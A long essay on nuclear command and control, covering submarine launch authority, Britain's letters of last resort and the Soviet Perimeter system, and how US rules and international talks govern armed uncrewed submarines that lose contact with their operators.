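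Letting more places send the code would reduce the risk in the last row. The United States has command posts in aircraft as well as on the ground, and an enemy would have to destroy or silence all of them. If there were three, each with an independent one in ten chance of being lost, the chance of losing all three would be one in a thousand. But every extra place adds people who could misuse or leak the code. A lock that takes the capability to launch away from the crew gives part of it to whoever holds the codes ashore.

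People who worry most about whether weapons will always work when ordered may also weaken a lock after it is installed. Blair (2015), a former missile launch officer who became a scholar at Princeton, maintained that until 1977 the code for unlocking America's Minuteman missiles was eight zeros and that the crews knew it. The air force told Congress that nobody had ever used such a code to enable or launch a Minuteman. If Blair was right, the missiles had locks, but the crews could open them without being sent the code.

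The 1992 committee also looked at devices that could destroy a missile in flight. These would give a president a way to undo a mistaken launch, which neither navy has now, but an enemy who learned the destruct code could use it to stop a retaliatory attack. NTI found little public information about what the committee recommended on this, or whether anyone acted on it.

The American choice seems right to me for a country with many protected command posts, because the code is unlikely to be lost and the lock guards against errors that even a loyal crew can make. Britain would give up more by using such a lock, since it has fewer places to send a code from and only one boat on patrol at a time. Without the lock, it accepts the risk that a crew acting together could launch without an order.

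### What a clean record can show

No missile submarine is known to have launched a nuclear missile without authority, but there have been too few patrols to show that the risk is negligible.

Suppose that every patrol carries the same small chance p of an unauthorised launch, and that one patrol has no effect on another. The chance of getting through n patrols without such a launch is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians take as the 95 per cent upper bound the value of p at which a clean record would have had only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

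(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

American missile submarines have made roughly 4,000 patrols since 1960. With n = 4,000, the upper bound on the risk of an unauthorised launch is 0.075 per cent per patrol, or about one in 1,300. At that risk, a fleet that made 30 patrols a year would have about a 2 per cent chance of an unauthorised launch every year. The true risk may be far lower, but we can't establish that from the patrol record alone.

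The British record is shorter. Gower says the Ministry of Defence has kept records of every patrol since 1968, but gives no total. Britain has had a boat on patrol continuously since 1969. If patrols have lasted ten weeks on average, there have been about 300, and the bound is 1 per cent per patrol. A record of 57 clean years is compatible with a risk of about 5 per cent a year.

Patrols also differ too much to count as equal units. In November 2026 the British submarine *Vengeance* came home after 217 days, beating a record that *Vanguard* had set earlier in the year, according to Forces News' *Are record-breaking patrols pushing Royal Navy submarine crews to breaking point?*. That patrol lasted three times as long as my assumed average. *UK Trident submarine completes record 217-day patrol amid fleet strain* (Singsit, 2026) notes that it was far longer than the deterrent was designed for.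 Counting days at sea would account for the difference in length, but the last month of such a patrol may well be riskier than the first, when the crew is fresh.

The American total also includes patrols from both before and after the navy added the coded device. The count leaves out B-59 because it carried a nuclear torpedo and no missiles, though it came closer to using a nuclear weapon than any missile submarine is known to have come.

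A more serious difficulty is that nobody had much reason to launch during nearly all these patrols. Some coincided with dangerous crises, but none with a nuclear war. The calculation assumes that future patrols will resemble past ones, but the risk that matters most probably falls in a few days that would not resemble them. Outsiders also don't know how often anyone has tried to launch without authority. If nobody ever has, the clean record reflects the navies' choice of people, and the keys and locks have never been tested by a real attempt.

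On the "always" side, Gower says that in more than 50 years the British system has never failed to deliver a test firing message when required. These drills use separate codes and dummy information so that nobody can mistake them for real orders, and some continue as far as a simulated launch. They are good evidence that a message will get through in peacetime. But no crew has ever received an order to launch nuclear missiles at an enemy, so there is no record of how crews respond to one.

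Missile submarine patrols are therefore a more limited precedent for an armed uncrewed submarine than their number suggests. Thousands of crews have waited for an order without firing, which is evidence that crews can follow a rule of positive control during long periods out of sight. Their restraint is very weak evidence of how well the same captains would have chosen targets themselves.

### What the captain still does

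A firing message's 150 characters can hold a plan, a time and some codes, but not the reasons for the order. Knight-Boyle writes that members of the American armed forces must refuse an illegal order, and that officers in a command centre would question a president who called without warning to demand a strike. A submarine captain has no one to question. He can confirm that the order came from the right place, but he has almost no information for judging whether it is lawful or wise.

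The captain can still prevent a launch that others have ordered. The 1986 navy memo let an American captain stop the process at any time, and a British captain could presumably do so by refusing to bring the boat to launch depth. Navies train their crews to expect that nobody will use this power without good cause, such as a missile fault or doubt about the message. Commander John Cage, the captain of the *Pennsylvania*, told Sagalyn that nobody aboard wanted a launch, but "if tasked, we are going to execute that mission."

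The captain needs a great deal of skill to keep the boat hidden for months without losing the broadcast, reach a firing position in time and hold the boat steady at the right depth while the missiles launch. The captain of an attack submarine uses the same skills to hunt a ship and then decides whether to sink it, but under routine procedure a missile submarine's captain carries out a decision to fire that the president or prime minister has already made.

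## What do the British letters of last resort leave to the captain?

A British captain may open the letter of last resort only if the prime minister, any deputies and the means of sending a firing message all seem to be gone. How much the captain then decides depends on what the prime minister wrote, which nobody else knows.

### From Downing Street to the safe

Britain's top civil servant tells new prime ministers about the letters almost at once, according to ABC News' *British PM’s 1st day at 10 Downing St. will stretch from nuclear*. Jersey Evening Post's *‘Grim briefings’ on nuclear option await Starmer on first day as PM* reports that the cabinet secretary and the chief of the defence staff were to explain what a Trident missile can do, then leave Keir Starmer alone with paper and envelopes. Il Post's *Quattro lettere su cosa fare in caso di attacco nucleare* (2026), published when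 Andy Burnham succeeded Starmer in July 2026, adds that officers bring drafts, which the prime minister may use or ignore, and a shredder for the spare papers.

The prime minister writes the same letter four times by hand, once for each submarine. Each copy goes into a safe inside another safe on board. David Cameron recalled asking John Major how he had approached the task. When a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unopened.

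Nobody can swap the letter on a boat already on patrol. Naval Gazing's *Letters of Last Resort* (2026) reports that Tony Blair was irritated to learn in 1997 that one submarine had just sailed with Major's letter. *Vengeance* sailed on her record patrol in spring 2026, so she presumably carried Starmer's letter for more than three months after he left office.

### What officials have confirmed

Peter Hennessy, the historian who also wrote about the Perisher course, learned much of this from insiders and published it while it was still secret. In the 1990s The Independent reported his account of how a captain would check that Britain still existed. Officials confirmed almost nothing until the Cabinet Office helped the BBC make a radio documentary, *The Human Button*. Knight, in *Finger on the nuclear button*, describes visiting the command bunker and watching a firing exercise aboard *Vanguard*.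 The documentary was broadcast on 2 December 2008, according to the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND, 2008), which condemned the programme. Gower writes that every facet of the current arrangements was classified until then.

In UKPOL's *Paul Flynn* (2015), Cameron told an MP that successive incoming prime ministers had given written instructions to the submarines' commanders. The Ministry of Defence had been refusing to confirm or deny that it held information about the letters, but in 2015 an internal review called this "overly-cautious" and disclosed that the ministry keeps each letter only until a newer one replaces it.

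The review came up again in *Command options for PMs’ apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held* (tompashby, 2026). On 4 July 2026, the publication 20 Working Days asked the ministry for any documents showing whether the options newspapers usually list were the real ones. The ministry replied on 16 July that it held none and suggested asking the Cabinet Office, which administers the letters.

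That reply fits Gower's account that Cabinet Office staff brief the prime minister on the options, since the papers may well be held there. It fits less well with Il Post's account of officers arriving with drafts, since we might expect the ministry to keep a copy. Either way, the published lists of options rely on unnamed insiders.

### Four options

Hennessy got his list from a "veteran nuclear planner", whom Arms Control Wonk quotes. The prime minister could tell the captain to put himself under American command, to make for Australia, to destroy Moscow or the capital of whichever country had attacked, or to use his own judgement. The list did not include an explicit order not to retaliate, but later versions do, such as the one in Forces News' *The mysterious instructions to Britain's Trident-armed subs in case of nuclear apocalypse*, which combines the United States and Australia into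 a single option. Perhaps by "make for Australia" the planner meant a decision not to fire. A prime minister could also ignore the drafts and write something else.

| Reported option | What the prime minister has decided | What the captain must still judge |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliate | Britain will strike back | Whether Britain has been destroyed, and by whom |
| Do not retaliate | Britain will not strike back | Whether Britain has been destroyed, and where to take the boat |
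| Go under allied command | An ally will decide | Whether Britain has been destroyed, and who now speaks for the ally |
| Use your own judgement | The captain will decide | Whether Britain has been destroyed, and whether to fire |

Only the last option, "use your own judgement", delegates the decision to fire. A captain ordered to retaliate is in much the same position as one who has received a firing message, except that the order is older and he has had to establish for himself that it applies. A captain who joins the Americans goes back to waiting for orders. The defence minister Luke Pollard restated in Hansard's *Nuclear Deterrent* (2026) that only the prime minister can authorise a launch. That rule is compatible with "use your own judgement" only if writing those words counts as authorising whatever the captain then does.

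An order to retaliate can also leave the captain to work out whom to strike. A reader of Naval Gazing pointed out that the crew must already know who the attacker is, whereas a surviving government could name an unexpected one. The blog's author replied that only a major European nuclear power could destroy Britain so completely that no successor government was left to identify the attacker. That was a good answer during the Cold War, but it is weaker if an attack kills the few people who can send an order and leaves most of the country intact. The boat carries what it needs to strike a wide range of countries, so it could physically strike the wrong one.

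James Acton, who wrote the Arms Control Wonk article, had heard senior naval figures suggest that a captain might use his own judgement even if the letter said to retaliate. With no lock on the missiles and no government left to court-martial anyone, a prime minister would have to rely on the crew's habit of obedience.

### How would a captain know?

The best official evidence about opening the letter is a brief that the cabinet secretary, Robert Armstrong, prepared for the June 1983 election in case Margaret Thatcher lost. *The Bomber Will Always Get Through* (2024), an article on the British defence blog Thin Pinstriped Line, quotes the brief at length. Britain's missile submarines then carried Polaris, the predecessor of Trident, and each had two sealed envelopes. The captain was to open the first if there were indications of a nuclear attack on Britain, or if "all Polaris and other naval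 broadcasts have been silent for four hours". It held instructions from the admiral commanding the fleet on when the captain could open the second, which was from the prime minister.

Four hours is a short time, but once it had passed the captain was only allowed to read the admiral's conditions, which remain secret. A Downing Street file on nuclear release procedures from the same period also remains secret, and the Margaret Thatcher Foundation lists it as retained. Accounts of the present Trident boats do not mention an admiral's letter. Gower says only that the captain must complete a "complex and exhaustive process" that has many stages and takes considerable time.

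According to Hennessy, the final check was to listen for *Today*, the morning news programme on BBC Radio 4, for a secret number of days. He pictured the captain doing this "deep under the waters of the North Atlantic", but the boat needed an antenna at or near the surface, because the skin depth in seawater at Radio 4's long-wave frequency of 198 kilohertz is little more than half a metre. The check is now out of date because the BBC has ended its long-wave broadcasts. It explained in WorldDAB's *Radio 4 broadcasts on Long Wave end on 27 June 2026* (2026) that the equipment was ageing and few people still listened. The check that replaced it is not public.

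Invented numbers help to show why a captain needs so many checks. Suppose that on any given day there is a one-in-a-million chance that an enemy has destroyed the British state, and that every British channel would then be silent. Suppose also that each channel has a 1 per cent chance of being silent that day for some other reason, such as a broken transmitter. If one channel is silent, the chance that the state has been destroyed is:

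0.000001 / (0.000001 + 0.01) ≈ 0.0001, or 0.01 per cent

In a million days, the captain would meet about 10,000 days of silence with an innocent cause and one day of silence because Britain had been destroyed. If the channels fail independently, silence on a second channel raises the probability that Britain has been destroyed to about 1 per cent, on a third to 50 per cent, and on a fourth to about 99 per cent. All four would fall silent for innocent reasons on only one day in 100 million.

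But the same boat receives all four channels. Suppose there is a one-in-10,000 chance that its own receiving equipment has failed, silencing everything at once. The calculation becomes:

0.000001 / (0.000001 + 0.0001 + 0.00000001) ≈ 0.01, or 1 per cent

Listening to ten more channels through the same equipment would hardly change this result. More channels make it less likely that all of them are silent by coincidence, but a fault in the shared equipment would still silence them all. The captain needs a separate receiver, or time to repair the fault. If the crew can find and mend 99 out of 100 such faults within a day, silence that continues after a day of repairs is about as likely to be caused by destruction as by a broken receiver. If they do equally well on the second day and the silence still continues, the chance of destruction is back to about 99 per cent.

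In a severe crisis the starting figure for the daily chance of destruction might be one in a thousand, and a single silent channel would then make destruction about 9 per cent likely. The captain's interpretation of silence therefore depends heavily on the last news the boat received. Channels are also least likely to fail independently in a crisis, because an enemy fighting a conventional war might jam several or attack the transmitters without harming the government.

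One link to the submarines failed in peacetime in September 2026. *Key UK Nuclear Deterrent Link Destroyed Over Yorkshire* (Campbell, 2026) reports that a tethered balloon built to lift a 1,500-metre-long radio antenna broke up during a trial. Campbell calls it Britain's only emergency link for sending retaliation orders to the submarines. The Ministry of Defence would not say whether the cause was weather or sabotage. The cause matters to the calculation because a saboteur might also attack the other transmitters, whereas bad weather in Yorkshire probably would not affect them.

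A single genuine naval message from a surviving headquarters shows the captain that Britain still has someone who can give orders, however many other channels are silent. Ordinary radio is weaker evidence because nobody authenticates it. Readers of Naval Gazing joked that Russia would have to set up a fake Radio 4, and such a broadcast might have kept a captain from opening his letter.

Forces News mentions a report that submarines briefly went on nuclear alert in 2004 when a power cut took Radio 4 off the air for 15 minutes. If that happened, 15 minutes of silence was a poor reason for alarm, and on Hennessy's account a captain would still have had to listen for days before opening his letter.

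### A threat worth making and wrong to carry out

A prime minister who writes the letter faces a problem that the philosopher Gregory Kavka described in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978). Suppose that threatening to retaliate would cut the chance of a nuclear attack on Britain from one in 100 to one in 1,000, and that retaliation would do as much harm as the attack. The threat would then cut the expected harm from one hundredth of an attack to two thousandths, which is one fifth as much. On these numbers, a prime minister who cares about everyone's lives should make the threat and mean it. But if the attack comes anyway, retaliation would only kill more people, most of them civilians.

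Kavka concluded that it could be right to intend something that it would be wrong to do. He also doubted that a good and rational person could form such an intention, knowing in advance that there would be conclusive reasons not to act on it. His later "toxin puzzle" shows the same difficulty. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day. You would already have the money by then, so you would have no reason to drink it. Since you know this at midnight, it is hard to see how you could sincerely intend to.

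David Gauthier disagreed in *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984). He thought people should judge the policy as a whole. If it was rational to adopt the intention, with all its risks, it was rational to carry it out when the threat failed. The usual objection is that by then the policy can no longer bring its benefits, only its harms. Gauthier largely accepted this objection in *Assure and Threaten* (1994). He argued there that an agent should go through with a plan only if doing so leaves the agent better off than never having adopted it, which rules out carrying out a threat that has failed.

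A living leader can put the problem off by making the threat now and deciding later, but a prime minister writing a letter of last resort will have no chance to reconsider. The letter is secret, though, and Gower points out that an adversary cannot rule out an order to retaliate, "whatever the PM has written". A prime minister can therefore order the captain not to fire and still get most of the benefit of the threat. The crew don't have to intend to retaliate either, only to obey whatever they find in the envelope.

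The bluff works only if nobody can guess what the letter says. Jeremy Corbyn said in 2015, as leader of the Labour Party, that he would never use nuclear weapons, so an enemy could have guessed what his letter said had he become prime minister. Denis Healey, as defence secretary in the 1960s, was one of the people who would have decided whether to retaliate if the prime minister had been killed. He later told the makers of *The Human Button* that he would not have retaliated even as bombs fell on Britain, because most of the dead would have been innocent civilians. The American Prospect (2008) noted that he had to hide this during exercises to keep his job.

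James Callaghan, prime minister from 1976 to 1979, gave the opposite answer in 1988. He said he would have used nuclear weapons if he had felt it necessary, but would never have forgiven himself had he survived. Knight wrote in 2008 that Callaghan and Healey were the only two decision-takers who had said what they would do. Forces News reports that Major, Blair and Gordon Brown have since told the BBC that they ruled out striking civilian targets, but it gives no date and quotes none of them. Naval Gazing looked into the question in 2026 and found an answer only from Callaghan.

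A captain told to use his own judgement must decide whether to retaliate when the decision is hardest, after the threat of retaliation has failed to prevent an attack. He might still have a reason to fire. One reader of Naval Gazing argued that a limited attack could leave most of the population alive but defenceless against an invasion that retaliation might prevent. The author replied that so many survivors would produce a lot of radio traffic, and that the captain should then find out what they wanted instead of opening the letter. That seems right in principle, but the survivors might have no working long-range transmitter and no way to prove who they were.

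### Less important than the legend?

Thin Pinstriped Line argues that the letters matter far less than people assume. A letter would be needed only if an enemy prepared an enormous attack without anyone noticing, then destroyed every person and headquarters able to send an order. As early as the 1960s, British intelligence thought such a surprise attack unlikely and considered miscalculation during a period of tension the greater danger.

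In such a period the government would have had time to disperse. Under 1980s plans, one deputy would stand by in Whitehall and another would go to the fleet headquarters at Northwood. Ministers could also send groups of politicians and officials around the country, each under a senior minister who might take control of the submarines if the others died. A captain would open the letter only if all these arrangements had failed.

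This is a good argument that no captain is likely to open a letter, and no captain ever has. It is less convincing as an argument that the letters are unimportant, because their main purpose is deterrence, which they serve while sealed. Armstrong's brief justified them on the grounds that Britain's deterrent would not be credible in all circumstances if the Russians found out that Britain had made no provision for a surprise attack. Officials nevertheless kept the letters secret until 2008, which is odd, because for decades any deterrent effect depended on the Soviet leadership suspecting that some such provision existed.

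Because no letter has ever been opened, the history also doesn't show how well a captain would weigh days of silence, or what he would do if he were allowed to decide. Even a realistic firing drill can't reproduce the belief that Britain has been destroyed.

### Other answers to a destroyed leadership

Britain delegated more authority over its bombers. According to the 1983 brief, the head of RAF Strike Command could order nuclear retaliation on his own responsibility if nuclear weapons had exploded in Britain and he could not reach anyone with political authority. The head of the fleet had no equivalent power because, Armstrong explained, bombers could survive only by taking off and would then soon run out of fuel, while Polaris submarines were invulnerable and could wait.

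The government gave standing authority to decide to the air marshal, who was in a headquarters in England and whose weapons would be useless within hours. The submarine captain was much harder to reach but had a sealed envelope instead, so isolation did not determine who received the authority.

President Eisenhower had faced a similar problem. In 1957 he approved advance authority for certain senior American commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time to get a decision from him or his successor, and by the end of 1959 they had detailed instructions. These stressed that communications might fail in an attack, and that nobody should take on this authority because of an accident or misinformation. Unlike the captain of a single submarine, these commanders were generals and admirals with large staffs and many sources of information.

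American commanders had much broader authority than a letter ordering retaliation gives a captain, because they had to judge the attack and choose the response. In January 1961 Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, warned him that a commander who faced a substantial Russian military action and couldn't reach the president might start a nuclear war on his own initiative. Kennedy still left the arrangement in place, and Johnson kept a revised version. The public had no documentary proof of it until the late 1990s.

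The Soviet Union's Perimeter system entered service in 1985. Despite its nickname, the "Dead Hand", it relied on people to launch the missiles, according to the journalist David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009). The leadership first had to switch the system on in a crisis. A small crew of duty officers in a deep bunker then watched for two further conditions: loss of contact with the leadership, and signs of nuclear explosions from instruments that measured light, radiation and shocks in the ground. If all three conditions held, the crew could launch command rockets, which would fly across the country and radio launch orders to the surviving missiles.

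Perimeter's instruments gave its crew better evidence than silence alone. In the invented example, a broken receiver could produce the same silence as the destruction of Britain, but it could not also make the ground shake. A captain in mid-Atlantic has no such network of instruments and may have to judge from radio silence.

Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on Perimeter, thought the system made war less likely, because leaders who trusted it would feel less pressure to launch on an uncertain warning. British ministers can also wait, because they know the boat at sea will survive. But the Soviet leadership kept Perimeter secret too, and Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer, brought it to wide attention only in 1993.

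Soviet designers had considered a fully automatic version, but the leadership rejected it. It is unclear how much the bunker crew could decide, since their instructions seem to have required them to launch once the conditions were met. Yarynich told Hoffman that an officer might still refuse because he saw no point in destroying the other half of the world, and that he himself would not have launched in that officer's position.

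## What may an uncrewed submarine do today when it loses contact?

When an uncrewed submarine loses contact, it does what its designers and operators prepared it to do within their navy's rules, with no duty officer aboard who might refuse to fire. The United States publishes its rules in some detail, while other countries that build large uncrewed submarines publish much less.

### Five vehicles

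The US Navy's Orca, built by Boeing, is about 26 metres long with its payload section and has a planned range of 6,500 nautical miles. The navy ordered it mainly to lay mines and received the first one, a test vehicle, in December 2023. Like B-59, it has to come up to recharge its batteries. Boeing's prototype could travel about 150 nautical miles on one charge, or 50 hours at three knots, so an Orca could probably listen for orders every two or three days. The navy has not announced that an Orca may choose its own targets.

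Australia is arming its Ghost Shark, which the American company Anduril developed there, with sea mines and "swarms" of aerial drones, according to *Australia's new Ghost Shark submarines grow some 'teeth'* (eNCA, 2026). Two weeks later, *Australia unveils secretive Ghost Shark underwater drone payloads* (Arthur, 2026) reported that the navy was already fielding some of its payloads. The vehicle will also carry supplies to the seabed, according to *Ghost Shark Extra-Large Uncrewed Underwater Vehicles' Payload Bay Seen For First Time* (Newdick, 2026). *Ghost Shark Uncrewed Submarine Shown Launching Aerial Drones For The First Time* (Newdick and Rogoway, 2026) describes a video showing a launcher with twelve tubes and two masts that the vehicle can raise. The masts suggest that it can come up to make contact, at the risk of being detected. Its endurance is not public, though Dive-XL, its American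 sister, has reportedly stayed underwater for 100 hours. It is also not public whether a Ghost Shark may release a weapon without an order.

Britain's Excalibur is an unarmed test craft, 12 metres long, with a planned range of up to 1,000 miles. In its best-known trial, in 2025, operators in Australia controlled it in British waters. The trial showed how well a link can work but did not test what the vehicle does without one. China paraded large uncrewed submarines through Beijing in September 2025, and satellite photographs suggest that it is testing others about 40 metres long. Chinese media mentioned mine-laying as one of their tasks. China keeps their endurance and their rules for losing contact secret.

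Russia's Poseidon is a nuclear-powered torpedo about 20 metres long, designed to carry a nuclear warhead. A crewed submarine takes it to sea and launches it. President Putin announced in October 2025 that Russia had tested one running on its own reactor. A reactor needs no air, so a Poseidon could in principle stay deep for its whole journey. Russian doctrine reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president, but it is not public whether anyone can stop a Poseidon after launch.

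### One frigate or any frigate

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) sets out the American rules and distinguishes autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones.

If the US Navy arms an uncrewed submarine with torpedoes and sends it to sink a particular frigate, the weapon is semi-autonomous because an operator has selected the target. If the submarine then loses contact with its operator, it may still search for the frigate, track it and choose when to fire, since the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon allows this. The directive does not require it to break off because the link has failed.

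A vehicle that could also attack another frigate of the same class, one that no operator had selected, would be an autonomous weapon system, and the navy would need permission from senior officials to build it.

Three officials must approve such a weapon before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Three must approve it again before the navy fields it, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. They check that commanders can exercise enough judgement over its use, that its design takes account of the risk to ships and people who are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed it. Before fielding, they also check results from tests in realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to confuse it. The navy would need new approval to use the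 vehicle against very different targets or in very different waters, so an approval for the open ocean might well not cover a busy strait.

A vehicle that passed this review could attack the second frigate while out of contact, subject to its rules of engagement. It would have to complete the attack within the time and area its commanders intended. If it could not, it would have to end the attack, because without contact it could not get the further operator input it would need to continue.

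These steps do not apply to the mines that Orca and Ghost Shark carry, because the directive excludes mines.

### Judgement before sailing

The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service cites a 2018 US government paper that calls the word flexible, because the right level differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. Human judgement here means that people decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not that they control it manually.

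A commander could make all those decisions before an uncrewed submarine leaves harbour. He might choose a patrol area with little civilian traffic, limit the mission to a week and permit attacks only on one class of warship. An admiral who sends out a crewed attack submarine makes similar decisions, but the captain then looks at the particular ship and decides whether to attack it. With an autonomous vehicle, the admiral may be the last person to make a decision.

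The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 sets out how officials can approve autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz, who led its 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system. Many people nonetheless believe that American policy requires a human "in the loop", meaning that a person must select each target, and Pentagon officials have encouraged this belief. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an official cited the directive for the claim that "a human operator has always been in the loop". That may be true in practice, but the directive does not require it.

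### The sentence that disappeared

The U.S. Department of Defense issued the first version of the directive in November 2012. Under that version, if communications were degraded or lost, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform was not to select and attack a target unless an authorised human operator had already selected it. The current version, issued in 2023, has no such sentence.

| Subject | 2012 directive | 2023 directive |
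|---|---|---|
| Loss of contact | A semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform must not select new targets | No separate rule, but an operator must still select a semi-autonomous weapon's targets |
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, area and other operational limits |
| Weapons that defend an uncrewed vessel | No exemption from senior review | Exempt if an operator supervises and the targets are equipment, not people |
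| Waiver of senior review in an emergency | Possible, but not for the legal review | Possible, though another paragraph still requires a legal review |

The missing sentence matters less than it might seem. Under both versions, a vehicle that starts choosing its own targets when the link fails would go to senior officials for review, and neither version would forbid it outright. In 2012 the sentence was one of the conditions for skipping that review. A weapon that failed the condition was not necessarily banned, because the next paragraph let senior officials approve weapons that fell outside those conditions. Under the 2023 text, a semi-autonomous weapon can skip the review only if it has no mode in which its makers intend it to work autonomously, and a vehicle that starts choosing its own targets when it loses contact has such a mode.

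Still, engineers could test whether a weapon complied with the old sentence by cutting the link and seeing whether it picked a new target. The 2023 directive mentions "communications degradation" only in a list of possible causes of failure, alongside jamming, decoys and coding errors. It adds that minimising failure does not mean never attacking anything in order to make the risk as low as possible.

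The exemption for defending uncrewed vessels will probably be of little use to a submarine. A destroyer hunting an uncrewed submarine would count as equipment, so the exemption could in principle let the submarine fire back with a weapon that hadn't passed the senior review. But the exemption covers only supervised weapons, and nobody could supervise a submarine that was hiding deep from a destroyer.

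The directive also requires any artificial intelligence in a weapon to follow the department's ethical principles, one of which is that people should be able to "disengage or deactivate" a system that behaves in unintended ways. This requirement is harder to reconcile with a weapon that nobody can reach. A timer or an onboard monitor could shut the weapon down without a signal, and a designer could argue that this satisfies the principle, but it works only for faults the designer foresaw. A vehicle that has misclassified a liner as a warship with high confidence may not detect any fault, and nobody ashore would know to stop it until it next made contact.

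### The rewrite of 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered a new version of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary of war (the defence secretary) until 3 September to issue it and required a yearly review after that. The memorandum mainly aims to get artificial intelligence into use faster and to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also calls for a secret annex, which may contain rules the public cannot see.

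The memorandum could be an obstacle for armed uncrewed submarines because it requires the department to make sure that its AI systems are "controllable", which it defines as being able to monitor what a system does and "take corrective action as needed". Nobody can monitor or correct a vehicle while it is running deep. Perhaps the drafters had aircraft and office software in mind, or would accept a correction made at the vehicle's next listening time. If the new directive repeats the definition, somebody will have to decide how long a vehicle can go without contact and still count as controllable.

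Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the speed of the rewrite. In his letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on American troops, allies or civilians. He also warned that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident, so that an ally would close its bases or airspace to American forces. An enemy could try the same with a submarine by making a neutral ship sound like a warship. Gallego asked for answers by 26 June and had received none when he spoke to NOTUS. Horowitz was less worried because he trusted the armed forces to insist on reliable weapons, but he too thought it would be useful for Congress to write into law that people make decisions about the use of force.

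The Senate Armed Services Committee had already approved a draft that would go some way towards this. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the draft as broadly supportive of autonomous weapons, though it would write the senior review into law and set up a register of failures and near misses. It would also require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, step in to stop it and take manual control. Read strictly, this would keep an uncrewed submarine from choosing targets while out of contact, but a looser reading would require only that operators could supervise the vehicle whenever it was in contact. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon. Congress had still not settled the bill in late October, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged it to include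 strong safeguards.

By early December 2026, three months after the deadline, there was no public sign of the new directive. The department may be late, or it may have issued the text without publishing it. Even then, a 2023 law requires it to tell Congress's defence committees about any change within 30 days and explain why. The 2023 directive is the latest public version and is presumably still in force.

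Some analysts want the new version to cover more. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that software that chooses targets and directs other weapons should itself count as an autonomous weapon. This would matter for submarines if a program ashore picked a ship from sensor reports and sent an uncrewed submarine the order to attack it when the vessel next listened for messages. The program would clearly need a review under the wider definition, whereas under the present definitions people could argue about whether an operator had selected the ship.

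### Who would command the vehicles?

On 30 September 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. According to DefenseScoop's *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command to fuse and enhance military drone* (2026), it will have "service-like authorities", meaning powers to buy equipment and train people much as an armed service does. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports from a panel two weeks later that each service will also set up its own part of the command. The department wants the command to begin work by 1 October 2027.

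A Pentagon memo of 30 November set the first deadlines for the Autonomous Warfare Command, including 7 January 2027 for sending the president a nominee to lead it. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command's mission is to work with industry to build and sustain large numbers of affordable uncrewed systems. The command needs legislation, but according to the memo, the defence secretary could delegate existing powers if Congress did not act.

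None of this establishes who would control an armed uncrewed submarine on patrol. The Senate committee's draft bill proposes a similar command that would train forces and write doctrine but use those forces "through other combatant commands". The American commander in the Pacific would still decide where a vehicle went and which rules of engagement it followed, but the new command's doctrine and training would shape what operators regard as an appropriate level of human judgement. The submarine admirals now count uncrewed vehicles among their own forces, and it is unclear whether they would keep them.

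### Geneva

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed them in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as blinding lasers. In November 2026, the convention's review conference extended the work of its government expert group to 2028 but did not open treaty negotiations. The convention's members decide by consensus, so a few unwilling states can delay an agreement. About 30 countries and 165 campaigning organisations want a ban, according to the Congressional Research Service. The United States does not want a ban and argues that automated targeting can hit military targets more accurately and harm fewer civilians.

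China has proposed banning some autonomous weapons, but its definition is narrow. Its paper for the Geneva talks in 2022 listed five features of an unacceptable weapon, and a weapon must have all of them to qualify. One is that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started. An uncrewed submarine on a long dive comes close to meeting this condition, though one that listens for orders every few days can eventually be stopped. The other four features include indiscriminate effects and an ability to learn beyond what its makers expected, and hardly any weapon a navy would want to buy has all five.

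In 2022, Britain's defence ministry instead ruled out weapons that select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". Like the American phrase, this wording leaves room to argue that a careful decision before sailing is enough involvement.

### Promises about nuclear weapons

States have made firmer promises about nuclear weapons. In 2022 Britain, France and the United States committed to keeping humans in control of, and involved in, all actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use them. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both are political statements, which no court could enforce, and Russia has not joined either.

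The 2022 promise is broader than the 2024 statement, which covers only the president's decision. The promise also covers the people who warn the president of an attack and those who carry out the order. On a natural reading, it would prevent a missile submarine's crew from letting a machine alone authenticate a firing message. Neither commitment applies to conventional torpedoes.

Poseidon shows a further limit of a promise like the one of 2024. If Russia's president ordered the launch, the promise would be satisfied, because a human would have decided to use the weapon. But at 60 knots, which is within the wide range of published estimates, a Poseidon would need two and a half days to travel 3,600 nautical miles. Two governments could agree to a ceasefire in that time, and if the Poseidon could not receive an order to stop, it would still arrive. Nobody can recall a Trident missile either,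 but it arrives in about half an hour.

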